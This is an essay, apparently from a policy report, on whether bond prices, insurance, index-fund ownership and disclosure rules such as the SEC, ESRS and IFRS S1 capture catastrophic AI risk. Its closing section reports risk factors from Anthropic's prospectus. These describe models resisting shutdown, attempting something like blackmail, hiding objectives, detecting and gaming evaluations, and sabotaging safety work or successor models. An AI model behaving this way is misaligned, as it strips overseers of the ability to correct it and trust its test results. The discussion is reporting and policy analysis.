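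Suppose a share and a bond would each pay $100 next year if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, both are worth $100 today if extinction is impossible and $90 if it has a 10% chance. Either way, one share buys one bond. Andrews and Farboodi show more generally that the ratio of prices between assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect to happen if humanity survives.

If a reckless developer raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point in the coming year, and only in that year, its shares should lose about 1% of their value, but so should its careful competitor's shares and everything else that pays off after that year. An investor could not avoid the loss by selling the reckless company's shares and buying the careful one's. The reckless company's managers would not see its shares fall behind the market.

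The ratio could still change for other reasons. For example, investors might expect regulators to shut down a reckless developer before it did serious damage, which would make its shares worth less in the futures where people survive. The drop in share price would reflect the expected cost of regulation rather than the danger.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

If extinction risk affects all assets alike, it might show up in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Either expectation would give people less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

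In the simplest version of the theory, called the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

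Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the argument with inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields show the real interest rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries also suggested a link between expected growth and real rates. The extinction part rests more on theory, supported by earlier research on how the risk of death affects saving.

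When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, they noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) was unlikely in that period, or investors were badly underestimating it.

One objection is that investors who foresee a catastrophe have little reason to correct the market. An investor who bets on rising interest rates because she expects extinction cannot spend her winnings if it happens. She could borrow and spend more now, but millions of people would have to do the same before rates moved much. She could still profit if other investors came to share her fear before the catastrophe, so the objection weakens the argument but does not refute it.

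In theory, rates could also stay low for other reasons. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about growth makes people save more, which pushes rates down. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which the people who set the price of safe bonds do not share in the gains from AI. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

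Even if interest rates behaved exactly as Chow and his co-authors expect, a rise would not show whether investors think AI is safe, because it could mean that they foresee a boom, a disaster or some of each. Share prices are no easier to interpret. Good AI might raise profits, but the higher interest rates that came with it would make those future profits worth less today.

### What happened to bonds when AI companies released models

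Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Yields fell, and the fall lasted about six weeks after a release. For some bonds, it averaged more than 0.1 percentage points.

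Many other things move bond yields, so the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also corrected for testing many bonds at once. With a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, the corrected p-value was 0.039, so random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With the 30-day window it was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

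The paper then sorted the releases using forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters moved the expected arrival of general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.040 for the longer one.

According to the simple theory, faster progress should have raised yields. Taken literally, the economists' basic model implies that each release of a better AI model lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. If the second reading is right, each release made investors less worried about extinction or less hopeful of limitless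 wealth.

Both readings are hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions restrictive. They also found that the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds shifted relative to each other. Extinction would affect both equally, so a change in extinction risk cannot explain the whole result. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other possible causes, such as AI gains going to wealthy people who save most of what they earn.

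In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the finance economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron likewise doubt that falling yields mean weaker growth expectations. They have proposed that good AI news makes US government debt safer by raising expected tax revenue. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the cost of insuring against a US default and found no strong pattern.

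The results also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier and those that moved them later, which casts doubt on the explanation that bonds respond to the speed of progress. Andrews and Farboodi, however, report that their results stayed similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models.

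These studies give some reason to think that investors pay attention to AI's effect on the whole economy, but almost none to think that they have priced the danger of extinction. Even if interest rates reflected that danger perfectly, they would not discourage any particular developer from cutting its safety budget, because that developer would pay roughly the same extra interest as a company that has nothing to do with AI.

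### What insurers will cover

Insurance could fill part of the gap, because an insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would want to know how carefully the developer worked and could charge careless developers more. But limited liability weakens the reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who bought cover for the full $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of his premium on covering victims' losses that he would never have paid himself.

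Shavell's model also shows when insurance makes people more careful. A fully insured customer takes the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If they cannot, the customer has less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but they would find it harder to check whether an AI model behaves well only when it detects a test.

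Anthropic's prospectus gives investors little reason to count on insurance. The company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says its existing cover may be insufficient and it may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

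Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Many older policies have no such exclusion and may still pay for AI accidents. New policies written specifically for AI can also have large gaps. Some cover a model only for the purpose the customer declared, and others exclude systems the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

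The amounts insured are small compared with the possible losses. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although sources disputed the figure. A $1.5 trillion loss would be 5,000 times as large. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself. That money could pay for copyright lawsuits, but the arrangement would not give an outside insurer a reason to inspect the company's safety work.

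A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can improve decisions about whether to take part in a dangerous activity and how carefully to do it. But they can also keep out companies with few assets whose work would be worth the risk. Compulsory insurance helps most if insurers can observe how careful companies are. No insurer could cover a $20 trillion catastrophe, though, so a government could not sensibly require that much insurance.

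The market for insurance against AI risks may grow. Insurers also struggled to price cyberattacks in the 2010s, and they responded by raising premiums, narrowing cover and gathering better data on risks. This approach is more likely to work for common AI accidents than for catastrophes, because insurers learned about cyberattacks from a steady stream of claims.

### Investors who own a piece of everything

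The analysis so far assumes that the shareholder owns only one developer. Most large investors, such as index funds, are diversified and hold shares in nearly every listed company. If an AI accident shut down the power grid, they would also lose money on their shares in supermarkets, banks and airlines. The developer's owners would then bear part of a cost that is an externality for the developer.

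Madison Condon, a law professor, developed this argument in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), using climate change as her main case. She calculated that if ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions, a large diversified owner would lose less on its oil shares than it would gain elsewhere in its portfolio from avoiding climate damage. The owner would therefore have a financial reason to push the two companies to cut emissions.

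Jeffrey Gordon, also a law professor, reached a similar position in *Systematic Stewardship* through an argument about risk. By holding many companies, an index fund can protect its investors from the failure of one, but not from a danger that hits the whole market, which economists call systematic risk. Gordon therefore wants index funds to spend less effort on the performance of individual companies and more on reducing dangers such as climate change and financial crises.

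An AI catastrophe would be a systematic risk too. One hypothetical investor owns only a 5% stake in the $1.5 trillion developer, worth $75 billion. A diversified investor owns the same stake plus 5% of other companies worth $60 trillion in total, or another $3 trillion. The catastrophe would make the developer worthless and destroy a fifth of the other companies' value. As before, its probability is 1%, and skipping the precaution adds 2% to the developer's equity.

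| | Owns only the developer | Diversified owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the precaution | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expected loss from the catastrophe | $0.75 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Result | $0.75 billion better off | $5.25 billion worse off |

The diversified owner should want the precaution, while the other investor should want to skip it. This supports Condon's and Gordon's view, and it holds even for extinction, in which the diversified owner would lose the entire $3.075 trillion.

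But the table assumes that only the developer gains from going faster. If earlier access to better models also raised the value of the other companies by 0.2%, the diversified owner would gain another $6 billion. It would then be $0.75 billion better off without the precaution and, like the investor who owns only the developer, would have a financial interest in skipping it.

A gain of that kind is plausible. Banks and retailers hope to cut costs with AI, and some of the largest listed companies depend directly on the developers' growth. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in thezvi. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic. A fund that holds all of these companies would lose money on several holdings at once if AI were delayed for long. Diversified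 owners of oil companies can hope that their other companies will prosper as the world uses less oil, but the companies that would suffer in an AI catastrophe are often the same ones whose shares have risen because of AI.

Diversified owners also don't count harm that does not reduce share values. In the example, the catastrophe does $20 trillion of damage, but the developer and the other companies lose $13.5 trillion between them. A death counts for these owners only to the extent that it lowers some listed company's profits, so a disaster in a poor country with few listed companies might hardly affect their portfolios.

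Roberto Tallarita makes this criticism in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, again mainly about climate change. "Portfolio primacy" is the idea that companies should serve the value of their shareholders' whole portfolios. Tallarita argues that portfolios capture only part of the harm to society, and that a firm managing many funds with different holdings has conflicting duties. What helps its broad index fund may hurt its technology fund, and each fund's investors can expect the firm to protect their interests. A company's directors owe their duties to that company, not to the rest of its shareholders' portfolios.

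Index fund managers also earn only a small fee on the money they protect. At a fee of 0.05% a year, preserving $5.25 billion for investors would earn the manager about $2.6 million a year. That might pay for a few specialists, but it is a small reward for a public fight with a company whose shares the manager's clients want to own. A catastrophe that hit every fund equally also would not make one manager look worse than another.

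Finally, Tallarita notes that stock market investors have little influence over companies that are not listed. If an index fund persuaded Anthropic to delay a model, Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI, which is still private. The fund would lose money on Anthropic, and the catastrophe might not become less likely unless OpenAI and other private developers also slowed down.

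## Financially material and ethically material information

Shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so a rule that requires companies to disclose only what affects shareholders' money will miss facts that matter a great deal to other people. Under financial materiality, a company must disclose information relevant to its value. Under double materiality, it must also disclose information relevant to its effects on people and the environment. Information is ethically material if it matters because of harm to others, whether or not it changes the company's value.

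### Four facts about a developer

Take a hypothetical listed developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

Suppose hackers steal the personal data of millions of an AI developer's users. European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $800 million. Investors would want to know about the possible fine, and users would want to know that someone has their data.

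A test then finds that the developer's newest model gives beginners measurable help towards a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the model, no victim can sue, and the developer has broken no law. The model is an obvious danger to outsiders, but the risk to the share price depends on how likely a disaster or a government ban is. The developer's lawyers could conclude that both are too unlikely to matter to investors.

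Next, the developer cuts its safety staff from 200 people to 120. At $1 million per person, the cut saves $80 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue, too little for most investors to care about. If those 80 people ran the tests that kept dangerous models from release, the cut is ethically material. If they repeated checks that software already did well, the cut is neither financially nor ethically material.

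Finally, if a rival releases an unsafe model, the developer could lose customers to the rival, or an alarmed government could restrict the whole industry. Either would affect the developer's value. But the rival caused the danger, so the danger is not one of the developer's own effects on others.

| Fact | Bears on the company's value? | Bears on its effects on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach with a likely fine | Yes | Yes |
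| Model that helps with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Yes |
| Cut in safety staff | Probably not | Only if testing gets worse |
| Rival's unsafe release | If it costs customers or brings new rules | No |

Some investors already sort AI issues this way. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee, was written for a Canadian non-profit that organizes investors. It lists legal costs and customer loyalty under financial materiality, and discrimination under "impact materiality", its term for effects on society. A third group, "systemic materiality", covers effects that spread across many companies, such as job losses. The paper's list includes "control of technologies" but does not mention biological weapons or mass death.

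### How harm to others becomes a cost to the company

For example, a factory that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year pays nothing for it in a country without a carbon price. If the government introduces a price of €80 a tonne, the same emissions cost the factory €800 million a year, so the harm they cause now matters to investors even though it has not changed.

Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), a company's effect on others can be financially material from the start or become so later, once the company can reasonably expect it to affect its finances (EFRAG, *2026 Revised ESRS*, 2026). EFRAG is a non-profit association that advises the European Commission on the EU's reporting standards.

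The biological test result could change in the same way. If a new law suspended sales of any model that failed such a test, the result would immediately become financially material. Investors might react even before the law passed, because a 5% chance of a law that would cost the developer $20 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion. Public opinion can also make the result material without any law, if hospitals and banks refuse to buy from a developer they consider reckless.

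A fact can also lose its financial importance. If a government shielded developers from lawsuits, investors would have less reason to ask about dangerous models, though the models would be no safer.

People who favour financial materiality sometimes point to these shifts as a reason not to require more disclosure, since serious harms tend to become costs. This happened slowly with asbestos and tobacco, where evidence of illness built up over decades before courts made companies pay. With a catastrophe, the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself, when disclosure would be too late to prevent it.

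### The case for returns alone

The best-known argument for running companies in shareholders' financial interest comes from the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. Executives work for the owners, he wrote, and the owners generally want as much money as possible within the "basic rules of the society". He argued that an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments. Shareholders who care about a cause can give to it themselves.

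Friedman was writing about spending, but his argument extends naturally to disclosure. If managers should serve only financial returns, they seem to owe investors only information about those returns.

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce applied similar reasoning to climate reporting in her 2022 statement *We Are Not the Securities and Environment Commission – At Least Not Yet*. She argued that existing rules already covered material climate risks, and that new rules would let regulators, acting for groups other than investors, tell managers how to run their companies. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has based his reforms on the same view.

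Friedman's argument depends on governments setting good rules, which they can't do without knowing about the danger. In 1970, legislators could learn about pollution by testing a river. But the best evidence of what an AI model can do often comes from tests inside the company that built it, sometimes before anyone outside has used it. If the company keeps those results private, the government may not know that it needs to act.

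His side can reasonably reply that governments can get the results directly, through a safety regulator that demands them in confidence and employs biologists to read them. A public filing that described which steps of weapon-making a model could help with might assist an attacker. Investors and the public could still learn that a test had failed and what the company did next, without the details.

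The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) repeats Atkins's argument that investors can ask companies for whatever else they want to know, and extends it to investors' "non-investment interests". A large pension fund can do this more easily than someone who owns ten shares. Another SEC rule, Regulation FD, stops companies from giving material information to favoured investors before the public, but it does not cover immaterial information. So if a developer decides that a failed biological test is financially immaterial, it can tell a large fund and no one else.

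### Investors who care about more than money

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged Friedman in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They agreed that companies should serve their shareholders, but pointed out that shareholders also care about other people. Friedman's advice to make money first and donate it later works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example was Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders worried about mass shootings could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it might be much cheaper for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

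The point applies strongly to AI catastrophes, because no donation would reverse one. Suppose that an investor owns $10,000 of shares in a developer worth $1.5 trillion. A precaution would cost the company $30 billion and save society an expected $200 billion. Her part of the cost is:

$10,000 ÷ $1.5 trillion × $30 billion = $200

If her vote decided the matter, she would approve the precaution as long as she valued $200 billion of benefit to others at more than $200 of her own money, which means giving their losses just over a billionth of the weight she gives her own. In practice, one small shareholder almost never decides a vote, but Hart and Zingales thought people would vote roughly as if their own vote would decide the outcome.

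Some evidence suggests that ordinary investors would accept lower returns for ethical reasons. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), by Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets, studied a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a real vote on its policy. About two-thirds wanted the fund to press companies harder on social and environmental goals, even when they expected this to lower returns. But the members were choosing among broad goals, and nobody asked them to give up the profits of a fast-growing AI company.

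Hart and Zingales were mainly concerned with how companies should make decisions. For disclosure, their argument implies that a reasonable investor may want to know about the biological test even if it will never affect the share price, because she can't vote her conscience on a danger she doesn't know about.

The objection to requiring disclosure of ethically material information is that investors care about different things. One may want every detail about animal testing, another about political donations, and a duty to satisfy them all would have no limit. Atkins's purely financial standard avoids this problem. Investors also disagree about AI itself. An investor who expects it to cure cancer may regard a year's delay as the greater harm.

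These disagreements make it hard for a company to know what its shareholders want it to do. They are a weaker reason to withhold the facts, because optimists and pessimists would both need to know how the model performed. A rule could also cover only dangers of mass death, since far more investors would care about those than about most ethical questions.

Cynthia Williams, a law professor, argued in a 1999 Harvard Law Review article that the SEC already had the power to require companies to disclose social information. The laws that created the American disclosure system let the SEC make rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Williams relied on the word "or" and on evidence that Congress in the 1930s wanted to make large companies answerable to the public as well as to shareholders.

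The SEC rejects this reading. It notes that Congress listed 32 items for companies to disclose when they sell shares, such as their business, finances and directors' pay, and argues that any addition has to fit that context. Where the law mentions the public interest, it also requires the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. The agency treats these as limits on its power.

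Supreme Court precedent supports the SEC's narrow reading. In a 1976 case about the Federal Power Commission and job discrimination, the Court held that "public interest" in a regulatory law takes its meaning from that law's purposes and does not let an agency promote the general welfare. Williams could answer that corporate accountability was one of the purposes of securities law. But the SEC itself now argues for the narrow reading, so a wider duty would almost certainly have to come from Congress.

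### When Congress orders a moral disclosure

In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Armed groups in the country were earning money from mines, and legislators hoped that publicity would cut off their income. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and up to $609 million a year after that. It could not quantify the benefits, which would go to people in central Africa rather than to investors.

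The rule also made some companies state, in an SEC report and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule in 2014 but struck down the required statement as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the law forced a company to "confess blood on its hands", even if its minerals had financed armed groups only indirectly.

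The court reheard the speech question and reached the same result in 2015 by two votes to one. Governments have more freedom to require plain facts in advertising, but the majority held that this did not extend to reports like these. The majority also said that the government had not shown that the statement would reduce the fighting, and that "conflict free" was a disputed moral label. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented because he considered the statement factual and thought companies could explain it.

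The manufacturers' free-speech claim covered only the label, so the court did not decide whether Congress could compel the rest of the report. Companies still have to investigate their minerals and file the report.

A law requiring developers to publish how many dangerous-capability tests a model failed would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to call the model "not proven safe". Requiring them to publish an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be harder to defend than requiring test results, because experts' estimates differ by large factors. A developer might still argue that the choice of tests carries a political message, and the conflict-minerals case does not settle that question.

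### The fate of the SEC's climate rule

The SEC's climate rule, adopted in March 2024 by three votes to two, was much closer to ordinary financial disclosure. It would have required larger companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, but only if those emissions were material. Companies would also have had to describe climate risks that were reasonably likely to have a material effect on them. A few requirements would have applied even when the risks were immaterial, such as describing the board's oversight of climate risks.

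Opponents sued within days, and in April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until judges could decide the case. The SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025, after a change of administration, and the appeals court put the case on hold that September without deciding it. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court refused in May 2026 to restart it.

Eight days later, the SEC announced that it would propose repealing the rule entirely. It now calls the rule a "dramatic overreach" of its legal authority and argues that the costs are too high for the information investors would get. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) counts more than 19,000 public comments, most of them form letters. On 31 August, the SEC told the court it was still reviewing them. The rule has never taken effect, and the SEC's 2010 guidance on climate disclosure still applies.

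An SEC rule on AI safety would face many of the same objections as the climate rule, even if it covered only financially material dangers. The SEC objects to the climate rule partly because it imposed dozens of pages of detailed requirements on companies regardless of their business. A short rule for a handful of frontier developers would avoid that problem, but it would still single out one topic, and the current commissioners prefer general rules.

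States can require disclosure without the SEC. Mondaq describes a California law that requires US companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions if they do business in the state, whether or not investors would care. California set a target of 10 November 2026 for the first reports, but the detailed regulation was unfinished in late August. A state could similarly require AI developers to report safety information, and the AI safety statutes already require some of it.

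### The European view

European law is based on the idea that a company has a duty to explain its conduct to the people it affects. A family living beside a chemical plant, for example, did not choose to invest in it and cannot protect itself by selling shares. The EU's 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) therefore requires large companies to report under double materiality. EFRAG lists trade unions, civil society groups and business partners as users of the reports, alongside investors and lenders.

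Under this approach, outsiders' need for information is enough to justify disclosure, so nobody has to guess what investors care about morally. It also informs people who may be able to act on the information, such as a union bargaining over a dangerous workplace or a campaign group taking evidence to a newspaper or a parliament.

The benefit is less certain for an AI catastrophe, because it could affect everyone. Moving house would not protect people from a pandemic as it could protect a neighbour of the chemical plant. Outsiders would have to act through politics, while a safety regulator with the power to stop a release could use the information faster. The European approach also leaves the company to judge which of its harms are serious enough to report.

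### How a company decides what to report

A company under the CSRD works through roughly these steps:

1. It looks at its business, locations, suppliers and customers to find topics where it is likely to cause harm. It does not have to search for every possible effect.
2. It judges the severity of each harm from its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people or how much of the environment it affects) and how hard it would be to put right.
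3. If the harm has not happened yet, it also considers likelihood. Ciferi's *ESRS IRO assessment guide*, which explains an earlier version of the standards, describes this as combining severity with probability.
4. It considers separately whether each topic could affect its own profits, cash flows or cost of borrowing.
5. For each topic that passes either test, it reports who is responsible, how the topic affects its strategy, what it is doing about the problem, and any measurements and targets. It leaves out details that would not influence a reader's decisions.

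An outside auditor then checks the report, though less thoroughly than a set of accounts.

The standards do not prescribe a formula, and EFRAG allows a company to use words instead of numbers if that is enough to reach a reasonable conclusion. Many companies still score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A developer that did this might get the following results.

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
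|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of users' personal data | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Biased advice about job applicants | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Help with a biological weapon that kills a million people | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the developer reports everything that scores 10 or more, it will discuss biased advice and omit the biological weapon. The mistake comes from the scale, on which a disaster that killed a thousand people might also score 5 for severity, the same as one that killed a million. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

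The EU's original 2023 standards contain a safeguard against this. For possible violations of human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so a company should not dismiss a very grave harm just because it is improbable. Killing a million people would violate their right to life, so the biological weapon should stay in the report. But the safeguard sets no minimum probability, and a company could still call the danger too speculative to assess.

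A company may also leave a danger out of its report because it has taken precautions. According to Compliance & Risks, a consultancy, EFRAG's draft revision let companies take account of existing safeguards if credible evidence showed that they made harm less severe or less likely. That makes sense for a factory with a tested filter. But an AI developer might rely on a filter that blocks questions about viruses, decide that the remaining danger is immaterial, and then not describe the filter, leaving outsiders unable to notice its weaknesses.

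### Where AI safety could enter

The European standards have chapters on the environment, workers, affected communities, consumers and business conduct, but none on AI. The chapter on consumers covers privacy and personal safety, so it would fit the data breach and a chatbot that harmed its users. It fits a biological weapon poorly, because most victims would never have used the model.

A more general provision could cover it. If a company has a material effect on others that no chapter covers well enough, EFRAG requires the company to design its own "entity-specific" disclosures. It must explain the measurements it chooses, and they must be relevant and verifiable. A developer could report how many dangerous-capability tests its models failed, who can stop a release, and how many people work on safety. Readers would then see if it cut its safety staff from 200 to 120, even if the cut hardly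 affected profits.

A developer that designs its own disclosure can also choose the tests that make it look best. EFRAG tells companies to consider comparability with others in the same sector, but developers do not all use the same tests. Without an agreed set, a 95% pass rate at one company may be a weaker result than an 80% pass rate at another.

### The international standard

IFRS S1, which the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in 2023, uses only financial materiality. It requires a company to tell investors, lenders and other creditors about sustainability risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The ISSB belongs to the same foundation as the board that writes the accounting rules used in most of the world, and each country decides whether to adopt the ISSB's standards.

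Harm to others counts under IFRS S1 if it could hurt the company financially, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. The data breach would qualify, but the biological test would qualify only if it threatened the developer's finances. *Revised ESRS open for public feedback*, a 2026 article by the consultancy Black Sun Global, notes that investors active in Europe and elsewhere will have to keep dealing with both approaches.

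IFRS S1 treats unlikely disasters more carefully than Item 303, the SEC's rule on known trends. It requires companies to consider whether low-probability, high-impact outcomes might be material, either alone or together. For example, an AI developer might face a small chance of a biological attack, a stolen model or a model escaping its controls. Each might be too unlikely to matter to investors on its own, but if any of them could shut the company down, their combined probability might matter.

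### Europe narrows its rules

The EU has kept double materiality but now applies it to far fewer companies. It had planned to cover large companies with more than 250 employees. Under *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, known as Omnibus I, which took effect in March 2026, a European company has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly revenue (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). According to EY (2026), this cuts the number of companies covered by more than 80%. The change aims to boost competitiveness, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

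These thresholds measure a company's size, not the danger of its products, so a European developer with 900 employees would be exempt regardless of what its models could do.

The EU also simplified the standards. Nexio Projects' *The EU has published its draft revised ESRS for consultation* (May 2026) noted earlier reports that the European Commission might move closer to the ISSB's approach, which would have weakened double materiality. The Commission decided against that change. The final version took effect on 10 November 2026 and becomes compulsory for the 2027 financial year, with the first reports due in 2028. According to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*, the revision cuts compulsory items by about 60%, but companies' work will probably not shrink by as much.

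EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, including savings for their suppliers and customers. It found the value of the reports to readers hard to quantify and assessed it mostly in words. A comparison of costs and benefits will tend to favour cuts to reporting if only the costs are quantified.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) makes two changes that could matter for AI. It lets companies omit certain information if disclosing it could seriously harm their commercial position, and a developer might claim that a failed test qualifies. It also lets firms that manage investments for clients leave those investments out of their own reports, so an asset manager would not have to describe the dangers created by an AI developer whose shares it holds for clients.

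### What US developers may have to report in Europe

The largest developers are American, so the most relevant European rules are those for foreign parent companies. EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026) would apply to a foreign group that has more than €450 million of yearly revenue in the EU for two years running and a European subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million. A developer with business customers across Europe could plausibly pass both thresholds. Reporting is due to start with the 2028 financial year. The draft was open for comment until 31 October 2026 and is not yet law.

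These reports would cover only the group's effects on people and the environment. An American developer would therefore disclose dangers to its investors in SEC filings and dangers to everyone else in its European report. The draft contains the same duty to design disclosures for topics that the standards do not cover, which could include a model's help with biological weapons.

But if the parent does not write the report, the subsidiary has to, and it may not know what the parent's safety tests found. It must ask the parent for the information. If the parent refuses, the subsidiary publishes what it has and states that the rest is missing.

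## What AI developers tell investors about catastrophic risk

American developers will not have to report in Europe for years, if the draft becomes law at all. Until then, investors who want to know about catastrophic risk depend mainly on the risk factors in companies' filings. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts the total at more than 70,000 words, or over four and a half hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

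*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) compares SpaceX's prospectus with the draft that Anthropic was circulating in September. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus (14%) and about 80 of 261 pages in Anthropic's draft (31%). Anthropic used only 48 pages to describe its business.

Page counts are a poor measure of candour, though. Anthropic's pages also cover protests against data centres, copyright disputes, possible taxes on AI, its dependence on a few large customers, and what would happen to the business if the public came to believe that its models were sentient.

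### What Anthropic warns about

Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build or run it without enough safeguards. It considers the danger greatest if people misuse such systems, weaponize them or let them act with little supervision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges that people inside it share this concern.

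Anthropic also describes how a model might escape control. The model could resist being shut down, hide information, or try something "resembling blackmail" to make people keep it running. Anthropic adds that the consequences of such behaviour could become more severe as models become more independent.

Testing may not catch these problems. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that models may detect when someone is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and may still be dangerous afterwards. Models can also develop unexpected abilities during training, and the company may discover them only after a serious incident.

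In the public version, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. As a result, the company says, its ability to measure alignment (how closely a model follows its developers' intentions) "may decline". A good test result in 2028 might therefore deserve less trust than the same result in 2026.

Anthropic's models also help build their successors, writing a large and growing share of the company's code and doing more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to control it, or plant flaws in the next model. Anthropic says such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. It also says new models might arrive too quickly for its staff to evaluate them properly.

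Anthropic's plans for growth include the same process. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A shareholder who asked the company to avoid the danger of this process would be asking it to give up much of that plan.

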